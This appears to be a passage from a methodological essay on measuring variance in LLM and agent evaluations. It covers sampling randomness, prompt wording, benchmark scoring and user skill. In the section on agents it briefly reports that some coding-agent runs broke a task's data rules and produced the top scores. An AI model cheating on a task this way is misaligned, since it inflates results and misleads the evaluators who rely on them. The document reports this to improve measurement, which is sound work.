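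The problem remains in newer models. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two equivalent sets of one model's first attempts at 980 web development tasks, both at temperature 0, and found that 11.5% of tasks changed between pass and fail. For a second model, 12.7% of 820 tasks changed.

People who run their own models can keep the order of the additions the same for every batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the time to serve 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% for a later version. Customers of a hosted service depend on the provider to fix the order, and some models no longer let them set the temperature. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore ran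 GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 at their default settings and its other models at temperature 0, so the two groups may differ in run-to-run variance because of the settings.

### What a fixed seed hides

A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws. If the model, prompt, settings and arithmetic stay the same, reusing a seed reproduces the output. Hydari and Iqbal compare this to rerunning a simulation, because the result is repeatable but still one draw from a distribution. A model that solves a task 60% of the time will always pass with some seeds and always fail with others.

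Wang calls fixed seeds and low temperatures "brittle" because they only work on the same model. A slightly different model makes different draws from the same seed, so chance still affects a comparison between the two. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on thousands of questions about compass directions, and its accuracy rose from 55% to 59% when the temperature was set to 0 and the seed was fixed. The paper still recommends those settings for most benchmarks because they reduce the number of repeats needed for a stable score. They are reasonable for checking whether a result can be reproduced, but they give a poor estimate of how much answers vary for users at the default settings.

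### Prediction noise and data noise

Wang makes the same split between run and task variance but calls them *prediction noise* and *data noise*. Prediction noise comes from differences between runs, and data noise comes from testing one set of questions out of many equally good ones. Averaging more runs reduces only the prediction noise.

For one model's pass-or-fail scores, prediction variance and data variance add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the model's average accuracy. If a lower temperature leaves accuracy unchanged, data variance must rise by as much as prediction variance falls. Wang found much the same when comparing pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. At the lower temperature, chance affects which questions a model gets right consistently,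 rather than which it gets right on a particular run.

When two models answer the same questions, an analyst can reduce data noise by taking the difference between their scores on each question. This is a paired comparison:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The last term is large if the same tasks are hard for both models. Suppose model A succeeds on three tasks with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and model B with 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Difficulty varies a lot between tasks, but B's advantage is 0.1 on every one. The paired difference therefore has no data variance, and its prediction variance is 0.19 + 0.18 = 0.37. Averaging enough runs would estimate the advantage almost exactly.

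Wang collected about 1,000 answers per question from each model on MATH500. In comparisons between models of similar ability, the standard error from prediction noise (variation in a model's answers to the same question) was typically at least twice the standard error from data noise (variation due to which questions are sampled).

The public results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, contain only one answer per problem, so they cannot be used to separate prediction noise (variation between a model's answers to the same problem) from data noise (variation due to which problems were chosen). Wang instead compared two training runs that began with the same model. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference between them. Comparing them problem by problem gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, just below the usual threshold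 of 1.96. Also averaging each problem's results over five successive stages of training raised the z-score to 3.5. Prediction noise was about six times data noise, so Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per problem would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its value with one answer.

Zhou and colleagues found much less benefit from repeated runs. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems and estimated that even unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. About 80% of problems had the same result in all five runs, so there was little run-to-run variation for averaging to remove.

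I think the two findings are compatible, since they concern different quantities.

Zhou and colleagues estimated one model's score on problems in general, and adding runs does not remove the variation that comes from some problems being harder than others. Wang's gains apply to the difference between two models' scores, where most of that variation cancels out. Zhou and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, while Wang found that prediction noise tends to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

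Their study also shows why repeated runs should not be treated as independent evidence. Five runs of 99 problems give 495 results, but results from the same problem resemble each other. An analysis that ignored this produced confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for estimating performance on new problems.

### Agents

An agent has more chances to diverge between runs, because each action changes what the model reads next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve configurations (three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings), for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points based on single runs could easily be luck.

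Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread, but it lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4% with one of the scaffolds. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, a Qwen model produced the same 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

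These figures also give a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from differences between runs on the same task. With its other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Squaring 0.015 and multiplying by the 500 tasks gives a variance between runs of about 0.11 per task. The total variance for a single attempt is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23, so variance between runs accounts for about half of it. The agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

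A stable overall score can hide differences between runs on individual tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point quality index, but 16 of its 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that developers can target a fixed set of failures, but not failures that occur on different tasks each time. Some benchmarks now require repeated runs. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task.

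*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied one task in much more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and the score was the chance that the program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. Each of six pairings of agent and model was run 52 times. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 difference between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. If an evaluator compared two agents on the same model using three runs each, the weaker agent would come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

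Those figures exclude the ten runs, out of 312, that broke the task's rules about data. The seven highest scores came from these runs, and including all ten raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133. Some of the apparent randomness in an agent's score may therefore come from occasional cheating, which an evaluator would miss without reading the submitted code.

The amount of variation also depends on what success requires. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on several research problems. On one, the gain ranged only from 44.3% to 47.6% and came mainly from switching to a stronger underlying model. Another depended on finding an unusual way to restate the training objective, which the agent did in two of the four runs. An average would describe the first problem well but would fall between two quite different outcomes on the second.

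### Changes between collection dates

Hosted models can change during a study, or between the study and an attempt to repeat it. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a well-known case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Scores can also depend on the host. Blackwell and colleagues ran the same small benchmark on GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

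Evaluators should therefore record the date, the service and the model identifier that the provider returns with each output. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) recorded all three, but had to change its plans because OpenAI replaced one of the chosen models on the day of the run and a host withdrew another before the study began.

Comparing early and late runs can reveal some changes over time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that the first and second halves of their runs on one model had the same average to four decimal places. This makes a steady drift unlikely, although brief changes could have cancelled out. Zhou and colleagues could not make this comparison because they submitted requests in bulk and did not know the order in which providers processed them.

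If conditions vary from day to day, the average of K runs on a single day has variance σ²_day + σ²_run/K. More runs on that day reduce only the second term. Suppose the true success rate is about 70% and varies between days with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of 200 runs on one day then has a variance of about 0.0025 + 0.21/200 = 0.00355, or a standard deviation of 6.0 points. Spreading the same 200 runs evenly over ten days cuts the first term to 0.00025 and the standard deviation to 3.6 points.

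## Measuring the effect of prompt wording

An evaluator who knows the run variance can measure the effect of wording by comparing the model's average scores on several versions of the same prompt. Published estimates of wording's share of the variance range from under 3% to about half. The estimates differ partly because researchers change different things in the prompt, score the replies differently and divide by different variance totals.

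### Building a set of equivalent wordings

Messing requires all the prompts in a set to measure the same thing. An evaluator therefore keeps the task or grading rubric and the inserted benchmark content the same in every version, along with the answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method mentioned earlier.

For example, "I've had a terrible headache since this morning. What should I do?" and "Terrible headache since this morning, what do I do?" could belong to the same set. Adding "answer in one sentence" would change the answer format. An evaluator can also study such changes, but should record each as a separate factor.

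Kunievsky and Evans (2025) point out in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* that even people find it hard to rephrase a request without slightly changing its meaning. They had GPT-4o-mini translate each English prompt through two randomly chosen languages and back into English, because a good translation changes the words but keeps the meaning. They used the resulting prompts to split the variance of a model's answers into parts due to what the user wanted and how the prompt was phrased, with the remainder due to the model's own uncertainty.

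Automatic rewriting can damage a question. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a Llama model replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a large benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. This lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 7.7 percentage points, while changes to sentence structure lowered it by only 1.6 points. In the paper's example, however, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", which removed the name of Maslow's theory, a term that a student would recognise. Some of the 7.7-point drop may therefore come from questions that became harder rather than from sensitivity to wording.

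Romanou and colleagues checked for this kind of damage. For the four types of change most likely to alter meaning, such as typos and deleted words, three experts compared the original and altered questions and judged whether the alteration had removed anything needed to reach the same answer. GPT-5 then applied the same test to 2,400 questions and found five failures, which involved words that carry the logic of a question, such as "greater than". The check shows only that a question still has the same answer, so a badly misspelt question can pass and still be harder for people and models to read.

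The set should also resemble what users write. An evaluator can collect phrasings from saved conversations. Alternatively, the evaluator can give several people the same notes, ask each to write a request, and restore any information they leave out. Paraphrases from a language model are cheaper but may be too tidy. Romanou and colleagues suggest that they could make a question easier for another model by standardising its language.

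The variance between wordings also depends on how often each phrasing appears in the prompt set. Suppose one kind of phrasing lowers accuracy by 40 points and all the others perform equally well. If a fifth of the prompts use it, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 40² = 256, a standard deviation of 16 points. If only 1% use it, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 40² = 15.8, a standard deviation of 4 points. An evaluator who includes one unusual prompt among five will therefore greatly exaggerate how much wording affects accuracy for users who rarely write that way.

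### Choosing how many wordings to test

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, give a method for finding how many wordings an evaluator needs. It has four steps:

1. Choose an error margin for the average score and an acceptable chance of exceeding it. Lior and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.01, or one percentage point, and a chance of 0.1.
2. Decide which changes count as equivalent, such as rephrased instructions, different spacing or different labels for the answer options, and draw wordings from that set at random.
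3. Run one fairly cheap reference model on a large pool of wordings (they use 100), and treat its average over the pool as the true one. Then draw many smaller subsets of each size n, and record how far each subset's average lies from the true one. The number needed is the smallest n for which 95% of subsets fall within the margin.
4. Draw that many wordings, run every model on all of them, and report the spread of scores along with the average.

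The third step is slightly stricter than the first requires, since it lets only 5% of subsets miss the margin instead of 10%.

A rough formula gives similar answers. If the scores of different wordings have a standard deviation of σ and the margin is ε, the number needed is about

n = (1.96 × σ / ε)²

For a margin of one point, an evaluator needs one wording if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, 35 if it is 3 points, and more than 750 if it is 14 points. The subset method gives a lower number, about 26 wordings in the 3-point case, because the subsets come from the same 100 wordings that define the "true" average, so a subset of all 100 would have no error. If the method returns a number close to the size of the pool, the evaluator should draw a larger pool and try again.

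Lior and colleagues tried the method with five models on three benchmarks and found that the number of prompt wordings needed depends on both the benchmark and the model. The number for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper limit for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so an evaluator may be able to use a small model to plan a study of a large one.

The method works better for the average score than for the variance component. Lior and colleagues apply the same margin to both, but on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.03 is a variance of only 0.0009, so almost any estimate would fall within a margin of 0.01. An evaluator who wants to know how much scores vary across wordings needs a separate target. With 30 wordings and normally distributed effects, the 95% confidence interval for the variance runs from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate, much narrower than the interval for ten wordings but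 still wide.

### Typos, paraphrases, formats and strategies

Researchers have used at least four kinds of change to study prompt sensitivity:

- *Typos* and similar slips leave the intended words the same but corrupt their spelling or spacing.
- *Paraphrases* use other words or another sentence structure to make the same request.
- *Format changes* alter punctuation, line breaks, capital letters or the labels on answer options.
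- *Changes of strategy* add something to the prompt, such as a worked example, a persona or a request to reason in steps. They go beyond wording in the sense used here.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of changing only a prompt's format. They treated a prompt as a series of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. They varied the separators, spacing, capital letters and numbering but kept the wording of the labels the same. They tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 points, but the gap reached 76 on one task with LLaMA-2-13B. In another case, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

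The 76-point gap is an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to a typical task. The gap between the best and worst scores also tends to grow as researchers test more formats. For normally distributed scores, it averages 3.1 standard deviations with ten formats and 5.0 with 100. Using the ten-format figure, the median gap of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, which is still enough to affect comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, it trailed by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time.

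Romanou and colleagues applied a wider range of changes to newer models. They calculated a brittleness score for each model:

brittleness = Σ V_prompt / Σ (V_item + V_prompt)

Both sums run over the benchmarks. V_item and V_prompt are the task and prompt terms of the earlier variance formula. V_prompt is an average over all questions. For example, a question that the model gets right in six of ten versions contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to that average, and a question that it always gets right contributes 0. Brittleness was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper limits because V_prompt also includes the run variance.

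The results differ greatly between types of change. For some of the models, the table gives the largest loss of accuracy within each type, in percentage points averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or other text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
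| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Llama3.1-8b would appear very robust in a study that tested only paraphrases and very fragile in one that tested only extra characters. The figures for typos probably overstate the effect on most users, because the default settings gave every word a 50% chance of getting typos. Adding more typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily in the two large open-weight models that Romanou and colleagues tested, so a realistic rate should lower it less.

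Changes of strategy account for most of the prompt effect in the plastic-bottle study by Haase and colleagues. The prompt explained 36.4% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4.2% of the variance in how many ideas a model produced. The small effect on the number of ideas is unsurprising, since none of the prompts asked for more. The choice of model explained 51.3% of the variance in that number, and differences between runs explained 33.7%.

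Five of the ten prompts used a different strategy from the plain baseline. Originality rose when a prompt suggested thinking across fields such as art and survival, told the model to avoid generic ideas, or gave it a creative persona. A worked example and a request to think in steps made no significant difference. The other four prompts made minor changes to the baseline (rephrasing it, reordering it, adding typing errors, and banning titles and colons) and scored about the same on originality. The 36.4% is therefore good evidence that a change of strategy can improve ideas, but it doesn't show that ordinary rephrasing can. Minor changes can still affect other outcomes, since the ban on titles and colons led to fewer and more repetitive ideas.

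For agents, Messing counts the whole scaffold, including its system instructions, tools and control loop, as a version of the prompt. In a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the interaction between 17 models and six scaffolds had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The published confidence intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs after Messing added the scaffold variance. A scaffold changes much more than phrasing, so this result belongs with the evidence on strategy.

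### Differences created by scoring or missing instructions

A new prompt may change how a model expresses its answer without changing whether the answer is right. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, they first used a common method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. The accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. They then let the model write its answer and used a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to judge whether it matched the correct one. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 percentage points.

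This comparison changed both how the model responds and how its answers are scored. The first method never lets the model write an answer, so some of the improvement may come from letting it write one rather than from the judge. On a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues found that results were about as stable with a program that recognises equivalent expressions as with a judge model. Evaluators may therefore be able to remove much of this problem with a better answer-matching program, which also avoids the variation that a judge adds.

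*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) shows why it matters whether a study measures probabilities or answers. Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of several benchmarks and examined the raw scores that small models gave to possible next tokens. Changing the template typically changed these scores more than changing the question did. But a multiple-choice answer changes only if a different option gets the highest score, so a model can be sensitive by this measure and still answer consistently.

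Incomplete prompts can also exaggerate the effect of wording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that state the task and the permitted answers. On MMLU, the base version of LLaMA-3.1 averaged 43.6% with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14.4 points across prompts. With the fuller prompts, it averaged 57.0%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points.

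With a minimal prompt, a base model often does not restrict its answer to the allowed labels. On a task that sorts news stories into four topics, LLaMA-3.1 gave each correct label an average probability of 0.025% or less. The evaluator then took the most probable of the four labels as the answer, but with probabilities this low, a small change in the prompt could easily alter their order.

Full instructions did not always help. In tests by Pecher and colleagues, the base versions of all three models did worse on the news task with full instructions than with minimal prompts. On a sentiment task, full instructions lowered LLaMA-3.2's score from 82.6% to 77.6% and raised its standard deviation from 5.1 to 11.9 points. Worked examples helped more reliably. Adding two examples for each answer option to minimal prompts raised the MMLU score of the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1 from 51.2% to 66.7%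 and reduced its standard deviation from 20.7 to 2.4 points.

Pecher and colleagues list the study by Sclar and colleagues among those that used underspecified prompts. But Sclar and colleagues gave each model the task's instructions and at least one worked example, so missing instructions are unlikely to explain their results. Their scoring method is a more plausible cause. They mostly compared the probabilities of the valid options, as Hua and colleagues did in their first method. The gaps between formats were even larger when Sclar and colleagues required the reply to begin with the exact answer.

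Messing's analysis of MMLU shows how much one incomplete prompt can change the estimated effect of wording. It covered 200 questions, four versions of the prompt, three models, three temperatures and eight runs. Average accuracy for the four versions ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the mean score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies to it were incomplete. Messing excluded this version because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the incomplete replies as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%.

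An organisation that always includes the instruction can rely on the 2.7% figure. If its staff write their own prompts and sometimes forget the instruction, the larger effect applies, and the organisation should fix this by supplying a template or allowing longer replies. Training people to phrase their requests better would not help.

### Why the shares differ

Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to changes in the prompt, while Messing attributes 2.7%. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions themselves, for example by adding typos, whereas Messing changed only the instructions around them. Romanou and colleagues also calculated the share of variance in a single right-or-wrong answer, while Messing calculated the share of variance in the average score for the whole test.

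An invented example shows how much wording's share of the variance depends on the total used. Suppose the variances for one model are 0.10 between tasks, 0.0001 between the average scores of different wordings, 0.04 for the interaction of task and wording, and 0.06 between runs. The wordings' average scores have a standard deviation of one percentage point. The table gives the wording share for four calculations, counting the interaction as part of wording.

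| Quantity whose variance is divided | Wording share |
|---|---|
| A single answer, with run variance counted as wording | 50% |
| A single answer, with run variance separated | 20% |
| The average of 200 tasks, 4 wordings and 8 runs | 13% |
| The average of 2,000 tasks, 4 wordings and 8 runs | 37% |

The first calculation resembles the one by Romanou and colleagues, and the third resembles Messing's. Averaging over several tasks or wordings divides the variance from each source by the number included. With 200 tasks, the task variance falls to 0.10/200 = 0.0005, and with four wordings, the wording variance falls to 0.0001/4 = 0.000025. Adding tasks reduces only the task variance, so the wording share rises to 37% with 2,000 tasks even though the model is no more sensitive to wording. A share of the variance of a mean therefore applies only to one study design and should not serve as a general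 measure of a model's sensitivity.

The shares in Haase and colleagues' study also depend on what the total variance includes. Their total includes differences between the 12 models, which do not affect someone who always uses the same one. Without those differences, the prompt and its interaction with the model account for (36.4 + 12.1)/59.1 = 82% of the remaining variance in originality and about 31% in the number of ideas. But the study used a single task. In a study with many tasks, the total would also include differences between tasks, which would lower the prompt's share.

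Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. In a human-checked sample of answers from Hua and colleagues' study, all 12 templates led to the same verdict, right or wrong, for 73% of questions. At least one template changed the verdict for the other 27%, and this figure was 48% on a set of very hard science questions. These changes mostly cancelled out in the averages, but they would count towards the variance within questions that Romanou and colleagues measured. Evaluators comparing average scores can often ignore these changes, but they matter to a user who asks a single question.

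The two studies' findings on rankings are closer than they first appear. Romanou and colleagues report that a single type of prompt change altered the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases, including those where only two neighbouring models swapped places. They ran each prompt once, so their results don't show how often the order would have changed if they had rerun the original prompts. Hua and colleagues report an average rank correlation of 0.92 between templates for four models, where 1 means an identical order. The smallest possible change among four models is a swap of two neighbours, which lowers the correlation to 0.8. With an average of 0.92, the order could therefore have differed in up to about 40% of the comparisons between templates.

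Other differences remain unexplained. Typos and similar errors lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points. Run-to-run variation cannot account for this loss, because it should raise scores as often as it lowers them. Hua and colleagues did not test typos, so their results do not show whether a judge model would reduce the loss. Romanou and colleagues used a program that looks for the final answer inside a fixed tag, and it may have missed some correct answers. They could test this by scoring the saved replies again with a judge model.

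It is also unclear why paraphrases lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4, even though GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases for both. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have made it more sensitive to wording. But when they let Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, its average loss from the most harmful word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points, so more reasoning might not eliminate the difference between the models.

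## Measuring differences between the people using the model

An evaluator can measure the effects of randomness and wording by sending saved prompts to a model. Measuring operator skill requires real users, each attempting enough tasks for the evaluator to distinguish skill from luck.

### When a difference counts as skill

An evaluator has to rule out luck, easier tasks, greater effort and prior knowledge of the subject before attributing a lasting difference between people to operator skill.

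Luck can produce large differences in a small study. Suppose everyone has the same 70% chance of success on every task, and each person attempts five. About 17% of people will get all five right and about 16% will get two or fewer, even though nobody is more skilled than anyone else. The share of the variance in people's scores that comes from skill has the same form as the generalizability coefficient:

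σ²_O / (σ²_O + σ²_rest / n)

where σ²_O is the variance between people, σ²_rest is the variance of everything else in a single attempt, and n is the number of tasks per person. If skill has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, σ²_O is 0.01. With σ²_rest at 0.20, skill accounts for 20% of the variance in scores after five tasks, 50% after 20 and 80% after 80.

The same figure is also the expected correlation between people's scores on two separate sets of n tasks. An evaluator can therefore test for skill by splitting each person's tasks into two random halves and checking whether the same people do well on both. Running the two halves on different days also tests whether the differences between people last.

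If everyone gets the same tasks, no one can score higher by getting easier ones. If that is impractical, the evaluator can assign tasks at random and include task difficulty in the statistical model. Differences in effort are more difficult to rule out, since people who try harder may do better on every task and so look more skilled. Paying for correct answers encourages everyone to try, and recording the time spent can reveal people who did not.

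Prior knowledge matters because a physics graduate can spot a wrong answer to a physics question without being especially good at using a chatbot. Testing people on similar questions without AI shows how much they already know. This helps in choosing training, since a course on using chatbots will not help someone who does poorly because they don't know enough physics.

### Designing the study

The design of *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) deals with most of these problems. The researchers recruited 650 people online for their main study and gave each a batch of 12 MMLU questions on maths, physics or moral judgement. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers randomly assigned the subject, the batch, the model and which three questions each person answered alone. Participants earned an extra $0.10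 for each correct answer.

The three solo questions provide a baseline without AI. About half of the participants also had to attempt each of the other nine questions alone before using the model. This shows directly how a person's answer to a question changes with AI, but attempting the question first may also change how they use the model. Someone who has already worked through a problem might ask the model to check only one step. Chang and colleagues therefore let the other participants go straight to the model on those nine questions.

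The solo questions always came first, so practice or tiredness could affect the comparison. *COMPLLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by giving every participant four kinds of help in four blocks of tasks and randomly assigning each person one of the 24 possible orders.

Tasks must also be ones where skill can affect the result. In pilot tests, Chang and colleagues found that most people could not do college maths questions and tended to accept the model's first answer, so they included only two such questions in each maths batch. A task that everyone solves can't be used to measure differences in skill either.

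Finally, the study needs enough people to represent the population of interest. With ten people, the confidence interval for the variance is wide, as it is for any random factor with ten levels. With 100 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.35 times the estimate, if the evaluator can measure each person's skill perfectly. Who takes part also matters, because people who do paid tasks online may have more practice with chatbots than, for example, hospital staff.

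### Overall level and benefit from AI

People can differ in how well they do without AI and in how much AI helps them. A statistical model can represent these differences with a *random intercept* and a *random slope* for each person:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + uᵢ + (β + vᵢ) × AI + tⱼ

In this model, p is the probability that person i succeeds on task j, and AI is 1 if the person has AI help and 0 otherwise. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50% and rises with p. The average level without AI is α, and the average benefit from AI is β. The random intercept uᵢ is how far the person's level without AI lies above or below α, and the random slope vᵢ is how far their benefit lies above or below β. The last term, tⱼ, is how easy the task is.

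The variance between people is σ²_u without AI and σ²_u + σ²_v + 2σ_uv with it, where σ_uv is the covariance of the intercept and the slope. A study that tests people only with AI can estimate the second variance but not its separate terms. The slope is a closer measure of operator skill because it leaves out what each person could do alone.

Guo and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the decisions of 232 people. Each participant read 28 conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the chatbot's last reply was toxic. They always saw a label from an earlier group of annotators. In one of four blocks, they also saw short explanations from ComplLLM, a language model that Guo and colleagues had trained to point out evidence the annotators might have missed.

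Accuracy was 49.8% with no extra help and 60.9% with the explanations. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was only 0.10 for the random intercept (95% interval 0.01 to 0.24) but 0.46 for the random slope for the explanations (0.21 to 0.67). For a person who starts at 50%, the average benefit of 0.45 log-odds raises accuracy to 61%. A person with a slope one standard deviation above average would reach 71%, and one with a slope one standard deviation below would stay at 50%. If the slopes follow a normal distribution, about one person in six gets no benefit or does worse.

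Testing people without AI would therefore have been a poor way to find those who would do best with it. But people may still have differed in their ability to judge toxicity, despite the small intercept. Guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time, so the task may have been too hard for those differences to appear.

The slope also comes from only one block of seven conversations per person. Someone who lost concentration during that block would seem to benefit little from AI, and only a second block on another occasion could show whether the difference persists. Participants read ready-made explanations and wrote no prompts, so the slope reflects their skill in using advice but not in asking for it.

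### Accuracy with and without users

The full ChatBench data set, which includes two pilot studies, covers 396 questions and 7,336 conversations. Chang and colleagues also tested each model on each question without a user, 50 times with each of three prompting methods. They then compared the accuracy of the models alone with the accuracy of people using them.

The usual benchmark method, which makes the model answer with a single letter, predicted users' accuracy poorly. With worked examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy under this method differed from users' accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points across the subjects and models. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points, but the correlation between the model's accuracy and users' accuracy across questions was still only about 0.45. If users' accuracy on each question had matched the model's, chance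 would have lowered the correlation only to between 0.88 and 0.94.

The difference between the models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models gave free-form answers on their own, by 9 points when people used the model from the start, and by 5 points when people attempted the question themselves first. A company that chose a model based on the 25-point difference would overestimate how much its staff would gain from the stronger one.

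Part of the explanation is that people usually don't use a model the way a benchmark does. Users sent a near-exact copy of the question, received an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which the user got a question wrong even though GPT-4o had answered it correctly all 50 times on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Most of these users had not copied the question closely, and many had asked a related question that left out something important.

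Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes. They were more accurate than the model itself on 44% of questions with Llama-3.1-8b and on 15% with GPT-4o. Among participants who first answered alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the model, and 10% of right answers became wrong.

A formula that combined a question's accuracy for people alone and for the model alone only partly predicted the accuracy of people using the model, with a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63. Results with users therefore also depend on what happens in the conversation, which testing people or the model alone cannot measure.

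### Separating solo from collaborative ability

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) used *item response theory* to analyse data from 667 people. This method from educational testing estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the log-odds of a correct answer are θᵢ − bⱼ, where θᵢ is the person's ability and bⱼ is the question's difficulty. Riedl and Weidmann also estimated a second ability for each person, κᵢ, for working with AI. The two abilities give much the same information as an intercept and a slope.

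Riedl and Weidmann report in their summary of the work that, on average, GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama-3.1-8b raised it by 23. The work has the same models as ChatBench, some of the same subjects and a similar number of participants, so it is probably a new analysis of ChatBench data. If so, the two papers are not independent evidence.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that treating the two abilities as separate clearly improved the model's predictions. People who benefited more on questions the AI could solve alone also tended to benefit more on questions it could not, with a correlation of 0.80 (interval 0.53 to 0.96). This is good evidence that the ability persists across tasks, and it suggests that people were doing more than copying correct answers. But if the data do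 come from ChatBench, each person answered all their questions in one sitting, so the result does not show that the ability persists over time.

Riedl and Weidmann also report that people with lower ability gained the most from AI. Statistical effects alone can produce this pattern. For example, suppose everyone has a true success rate of 50% alone and 75% with AI, and answers three questions alone. One person in eight will get all three wrong by chance and appear to gain 75 points on average, and one in eight will get all three right and appear to lose 25. An item response model reduces this problem because it estimates ability instead of subtracting raw scores.

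The other effect comes from measuring gains in percentage points. A benefit of 1.2 on the log-odds scale raises one person from 50% to 77% and another from 90% to 97%. The first person gains 27 points and the second gains 7, although their random slopes are the same. Before concluding that weaker users are better at using AI, an evaluator should therefore check whether they still gain more on the log-odds scale.

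Perspective-taking may explain some of the differences in collaborative ability. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who were better at working out what others know, and adapting to it, performed better with AI but not when working alone. General effort is an unlikely explanation, because hard-working people should do better in both situations. Participants could still have differed in how much effort they put into writing messages.

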